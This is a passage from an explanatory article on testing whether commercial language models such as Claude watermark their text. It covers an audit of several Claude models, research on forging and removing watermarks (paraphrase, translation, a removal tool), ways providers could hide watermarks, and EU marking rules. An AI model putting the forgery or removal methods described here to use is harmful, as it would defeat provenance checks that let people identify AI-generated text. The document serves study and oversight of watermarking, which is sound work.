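| Haiku 4.5 | September | no | 1 | 1.00 | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| Haiku 4.5 | November | unclear (see below) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
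| Sonnet 5.5 | November | yes | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Haiku 5.5 | November | yes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.89 |

Sonnet 5 is the most informative case because Desyatirikov could compare the same model before and after Anthropic marked it. On identical prompts, its shift rose from 0.12 to 0.47. The marked model chose kiwis more often than usual after a final 1, 2, 7, 8 or 9 and less often after 3, 4, 5 or 6, exactly as Fable had. With only nine digits, a correlation of 0.53 could easily arise by chance, but one of 0.86 rarely would. Under the rules for the November runs, Sonnet 5's p-value of 0.016 was again inconclusive.

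Sonnet 5.5 met the rule for detection. Haiku 5.5 did not, because it chose kiwis so often that *S* stayed at 0. Its shift still followed Fable's pattern most closely. None of the four models refused a request.

The audit found almost no sign of a watermark in Haiku 4.5, and Desyatirikov did not explain why. In December, Anthropic warned that its text may not reliably carry the watermark when a user changes the temperature or other sampling settings. That alone doesn't explain the result, because the audit used the default settings.

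The null result for Haiku 4.5 may mean that the model wasn't marked yet. In the 10 November version of Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Sonnet 5 has three ticks, two for text watermarks and one for the signed credentials that Claude attaches to files. Haiku 4.5 has only one tick, probably for file credentials, and Anthropic had not changed this by 13 November. The page already had a warning about sampling settings, but it applied only to Sonnet 4.6. By December, Haiku 4.5 had all three ticks and the warning. If Haiku 4.5 was still unmarked in November, it was a control, and a working test should have found no watermark.

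### Is it the watermark?

Desyatirikov considers three explanations for the shift: a watermark, the model's own preferences, and the refusal filter. The filter is the least plausible, because Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 showed the same pattern without refusing anything.

The September data from Fable couldn't distinguish a watermark from a natural preference, even with two clean controls. Desyatirikov ran the forty-digit test on Qwen3-8B without a watermark and found a shift of 0.59, slightly larger than Fable's. The test gave a false alarm in all five simulated runs with fifty replies per combination. On both models, the shift nearly vanished when the prompt spelled out the compact number for the model to copy. A watermark that includes the prompt in its history would have the same effect, so this result didn't separate the two explanations either.

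The change in Sonnet 5 is much harder to explain as a natural preference. Anthropic doesn't say whether it changed anything else about the model between September and November, so an unrelated update could be the cause. But that update would have had to give Sonnet 5 the same odd preferences as Fable, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A watermark would do this if the models shared keys. Anthropic's token counter splits the forty digits the same way for all of them, so the watermark would have the same context in each model and favour the same fruits.

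Another run on Fable fits this explanation, though less firmly. Desyatirikov changed the first 39 digits and kept the last nine. The shift was still 0.51, but kiwis were now favoured after different digits. A simple preference for kiwis after a 1 should have persisted, whereas a watermark that depends on several tokens would produce a new pattern. Refusals again clustered by digit, and the main test did not reject the null hypothesis.

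Desyatirikov concludes that a watermark is the most plausible explanation, and the evidence supports that conclusion. If Haiku 4.5 had no watermark in November, the main objection to that conclusion no longer holds.

### What a tester can conclude

The first item in Desyatirikov's closing checklist for testers is to try the exact prompt and sample size on a known watermark before using them on a commercial model. If the test then finds nothing on the commercial model, it rules out only watermarks it could have detected. The published Red-Green test can detect a watermark only if the bias is strong enough, the context fits within the tokens the tester controls, and the software treats a context copied from the prompt as new. The same limits apply to the 2024 tests that found no watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini.

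The test also works only if the provider reuses keys, so it would fail if every reply used a new one. Gloaguen and colleagues still detected Red-Green watermarks when the provider picked one of three keys at random for each reply, because the keys' biases didn't cancel out on average.

The checklist also includes whether the model's choice is uncertain for each prompt, not just overall. One list of fruits looked balanced across all of Fable's replies, but the most common fruit for each prompt made up 80% of the answers to that prompt on average, so a watermark could have little effect on the choice.

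Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the model's choice depends on the context in a way that chance doesn't explain. To attribute this to a watermark, the tester must also rule out natural preferences and selective refusals. Comparing the model with an unmarked one from the same family helps, but comparing the same model with and without its watermark is much better. Even a detector that has the watermark key would only confirm that the replies are marked, not that the mark caused the dependence on context.

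Now that Anthropic lists every Claude model in its table as watermarked, nobody can repeat the September comparison. Given the warning about sampling settings, a possible replacement is to run the forty-digit test on Haiku 4.5 at the default temperature and again at a slightly different one. If the small change turns the watermark off, Fable's pattern should appear only at the default.

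## What does detectability mean for secrecy, forgery and removal?

Gloaguen and colleagues argue that a malicious user benefits from knowing that a model is watermarked. The user can try to forge the watermark (spoofing), for instance to discredit the provider with harmful text its model never generated. The user can also try to remove the watermark from the model's text (scrubbing), or switch to a model that isn't known to have one. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), by three of the same researchers, found both spoofing and scrubbing feasible against some schemes.

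### What an attacker gains

A presence test doesn't reveal the key. A forger has to learn which words the watermark favours in a great many contexts, and the Red-Green test covers only nine. In the group's later forgery experiments, the forgers learned from at least 24 million tokens of marked text, more than a hundred times as much as the Red-Green test collects. A forger could use the test to check for a watermark before collecting that much text. This has some value because these attacks generally give the forger no way to measure whether they have worked. But once a provider announces its watermark, a forger no longer needs the test.

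Removal depends even less on detecting the watermark, since someone who rewrites a text that turns out to be unmarked has wasted only a little effort. A research review by Nemecek and colleagues found that watermarks mostly survive light editing, but that paraphrasing with a second model weakens them substantially and translation removes them. Gloaguen and colleagues make the narrower claim that a user who has studied the watermark can remove it more reliably than one who rewrites blindly. That is plausible, but learning whether a watermark is present is only a small part of such a study. After Anthropic's announcement, a tool advertised as removing Claude's watermark received more than ten thousand stars on GitHub within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

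Avoidance is the only one of the three for which the user needs just a yes or no. However, the user needs to be able to trust a "no", and the tests are much worse at ruling out a watermark than at confirming one. Running an open model is safer, since the user controls the sampling software and can leave the watermark out.

### What else the tests reveal

The replies collected for a presence test also contain information about the watermark's settings. On open models, Gloaguen and colleagues obtained these estimates:

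| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Red-Green boost δ | accurate on every model tried, given enough replies |
| Red-Green context length | correct on all three models tried, with 5,000 extra queries for LeftHash and 50,000 for SelfHash |
| Fixed-Sampling key length, true value 256 | 256 to 259 on five models |
| Fixed-Sampling key length, true value 2,048 | 1,831 to 2,107 on five models |
| Cache-Augmented variant | always told δ-reweight from DiPmark, but estimates of α were unreliable at higher values |

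The estimate of δ is actually an estimate of δ/T, so a tester who doesn't know the temperature T can't determine δ. Gloaguen and colleagues did not try to estimate γ, the share of green tokens.

Claude was harder to analyze. Desyatirikov could conclude only that if a watermark caused the shift in Fable's choices, its context is at most fourteen tokens long. This also assumes that he inferred Claude's token boundaries correctly.

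Nemecek and colleagues want providers to publish their watermark settings, and argue that this would not make removal easier because the attacks that succeed don't rely on those settings. Their argument doesn't cover forgery, which longer contexts make harder, although they also make the watermark easier to destroy by editing. The settings they want published are the version of the scheme, its strength and any rule for leaving predictable text unmarked. A provider could disclose all of these and still keep the context length secret.

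### Telling forged text from genuine text

The ETH group later found that forgery is less of a threat than it had seemed. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where a provider's keyed detector has flagged a text. It tests the null hypothesis that the text is genuine against the alternative that somebody forged it.

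A forger who learns from a finite collection of watermarked replies knows which tokens the watermark favours (the green tokens) only for phrases in that collection, and knows them best for common phrases. For other phrases, the forger has to guess. Green tokens should therefore be more frequent in a forged text's common phrases than in its rare ones. The provider can measure this with the correlation *S* between each token's colour and how often the token and its context occur together in a large collection of ordinary text.

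Genuine text can show a correlation too. Common phrases are often predictable, and the watermark has little influence on a predictable word. To find out what correlation to expect, the provider gives its own model the first 25 tokens of the suspect text and has it write a new continuation. If the rest of the suspect text and the continuation both have *n* tokens, the test statistic is roughly:

Z = (S_suspect − S_new) / √(2/n)

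For genuine text, *Z* should follow a standard normal distribution. For a given difference between the two correlations, *Z* increases with the length of the text. A difference of 0.07 gives a *Z* of only 1.1 at 500 tokens, but 2.7 at 3,000.

The main experiments used a Red-Green watermark on Llama2-7B, with contexts of one to three tokens and two different methods of forgery. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the tests caught the following shares of forged texts:

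| Length of text | Forgeries caught (range over settings) |
|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 16–62% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37–93% |
| 2,000 tokens | 73–100% |
| 3,000 tokens | 91–100% |

The measured false-alarm rate was no higher than 1% in any of these settings. But 3,000 tokens is more than 2,000 words, so a single forged email or social media post would often go undetected. The provider can join several texts from the same source to reach that length, as the researchers did for their long samples. They don't guarantee that the tests would catch future forgery methods, and think a more adaptive forger might not leave the same trace. The tests also require the secret key, so anyone falsely linked to a forged text would depend on the provider to check it.

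### Can a provider hide the watermark?

Simple ways of hiding the watermark mostly failed in the ETH experiments. Rotating among three keys didn't prevent detection: the Red-Green test still gave median p-values below 0.0001 on all three models tried. Gloaguen and colleagues also switched the watermark off for every second query on Llama3-8B. The Red-Green and Fixed-Sampling tests still detected their watermarks, and of the three Cache-Augmented watermarks only γ-reweight narrowly went undetected, with a median p-value of 0.058. A provider that did this would also leave half of its text unmarked.

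Switching the watermark off for individual tokens is a better disguise for Fixed-Sampling schemes, because the test looks for exact copies of whole replies. If each token has a 5% chance of being unmarked, only about 8% of 50-token replies are marked throughout (0.95⁵⁰), and copies become rare. The p-values rose accordingly:

| Tokens left unmarked | Key length 256 | Key length 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
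| 1% | 10⁻⁵⁸ | 0.0004 |
| 2% | 10⁻²⁹ | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.0007 | 0.65 |

The last figure in the table shows that, with the longer key, leaving one token in twenty unmarked defeated the test. That should barely weaken detection by someone who has the key. The result doesn't support Gloaguen and colleagues' conclusion that switching a watermark off for some tokens is an ineffective way to hide it. As they point out, the tester could respond by collecting more replies, but the provider could also leave more tokens unmarked.

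Another option is to mark a token only if the text just before it was hard to predict. The surprise of a token with probability *p* is −log₂ p bits. Four tokens with a probability of 25% each add up to 8 bits, while four digits that the model copies with 99% certainty add up to about 0.06. The Red-Green test fixes the text before the choice of fruit, so this rule would leave that choice unmarked.

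Gloaguen and colleagues added the rule to a scheme by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which the key and context fully determine each token. Raising the threshold weakened both the keyed detector and the presence test, which works without the key. The presence test weakened faster, so a provider could gain some secrecy with a moderate loss of strength. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the modified watermark as a proof of concept and didn't measure how well it survives editing.

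A provider might adopt a similar rule, leaving predictable text unmarked, for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Code is often predictable, which leaves little room for a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues applied SynthID-Text to two open models and measured how often a marked sample scored higher on the keyed detector than an unmarked one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rates were 78% and 82% for prose but only 55% and 57% for code. A provider would therefore lose little by skipping predictable text, though no provider says whether it does. If a provider does skip it, a test that relies on dictated text could miss the watermark even though nobody had tried to hide it.

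### A provably undetectable watermark

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, developed the idea of waiting for unpredictable text into a scheme with a proof. They require that no efficient algorithm *D* can tell the marked model from the original, even if it chooses each prompt after seeing the earlier replies:

|Pr[D = 1 with the marked model] − Pr[D = 1 with the original]| ≤ negl(λ)

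Here λ is the security parameter, which sets the key length, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ.

The software starts each reply without a watermark and adds up the surprise of its tokens. Once the total is high enough, it feeds the opening and the secret key into a pseudorandom function, whose output guides the choice of later tokens. If the threshold were 100 bits and each token added two bits, the first 50 tokens would be unmarked. A tester who repeated the prompt would almost never see the same opening twice, so there would be no consistent bias to measure. If the tester told the model exactly how to begin, the opening would contain no surprise and the watermark would stay off.

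The proof makes the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Undetectability requires no assumption about the model or the text, but detection with the key works only on passages that are unpredictable enough.

A working watermark with recurring keys has to change the distribution of repeated replies. If the watermark is undetectable, finding that change takes an infeasible amount of computation, so the watermark is hidden only from efficient algorithms. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, notes that undetectability against unlimited computing power is impossible.

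An undetectable watermark may still be easy to remove. Christ and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no undetectable watermark can be completely unremovable. Undetectability does prevent outsiders from learning the key, and *SoK* says this secrecy can sometimes make removal harder. Preventing forgery requires additional protection, which *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) combines with undetectability in theory.

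The scheme has not yet become a practical alternative. Gloaguen and colleagues didn't run their tests on it because it lacked experimental validation and existing evaluations suggested that it generated text slowly. Theoretical work has continued, but *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) still guarantees that a watermark will survive editing only if the passage is long enough and has a certain share of unpredictable tokens. In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues described SynthID-Text as the only scheme of its kind in use at consumer scale.

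### Secrecy under a duty to mark

Providers now have less reason to hide a watermark, at least in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required them to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated, with a transition period for systems launched before that date. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the limits of each type of content. The feasibility qualification matters for text because no watermark can withstand every adaptive attempt to remove it, as Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) point out in *Watermarking*.

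A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. According to the European Commission, signatories can rely on the Code's measures to demonstrate compliance, while other providers have to show that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. They must accept every commitment in that section.

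Signing the Code doesn't show that a company watermarks its text, since the Code accepts other marking techniques. Google has disclosed the most. It has published its method and a comparison covering nearly twenty million live Gemini responses. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had built a text watermark but chosen not to release it. Its concerns included easy removal, the number of people a detector would wrongly flag at scale, and the burden on non-native speakers who rely on AI to help them write. A presence test could still show whether companies that have signed but not said how they mark text use a watermark.

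The Code may eventually let anyone see that a text is watermarked without running a statistical test. *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, from the picture agency association CEPIC, quotes a deadline of 2 February 2027 for providers to make their detectors work together. One option is to put a "publicly readable signpost" in the content, which would show both that it is marked and which detector to use.

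### Checking providers without a detector

As of early December 2026, organisations eligible for the private preview of Anthropic's detector include regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools and universities, EU civil society groups, and some businesses that have to check their own Claude output. Everyone else has only prompts and replies, which they can use to run a presence test and check whether a model that its provider lists as watermarked behaves like one. The test can't measure how often the detector flags human writing or how much watermarked text it misses. To make those error rates measurable, Nemecek and colleagues want providers to release detectors that report a score rather than only a verdict, and matched samples of text with and without the watermark. They also want independent audits.

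They seem too pessimistic in saying that no external test could tell whether a provider gives each customer a separate key, a question they reserve for auditors. Separate keys would let the provider trace a text to the customer's account. A tester could run the same presence test from two customers' accounts and compare which words the model favours after each context. With separate keys, the patterns should differ. Matching patterns would be evidence of shared keys, but not proof, because a provider using SynthID-Text could vary just a few of its 20 to 30 keys between customers and leave most of the pattern unchanged.
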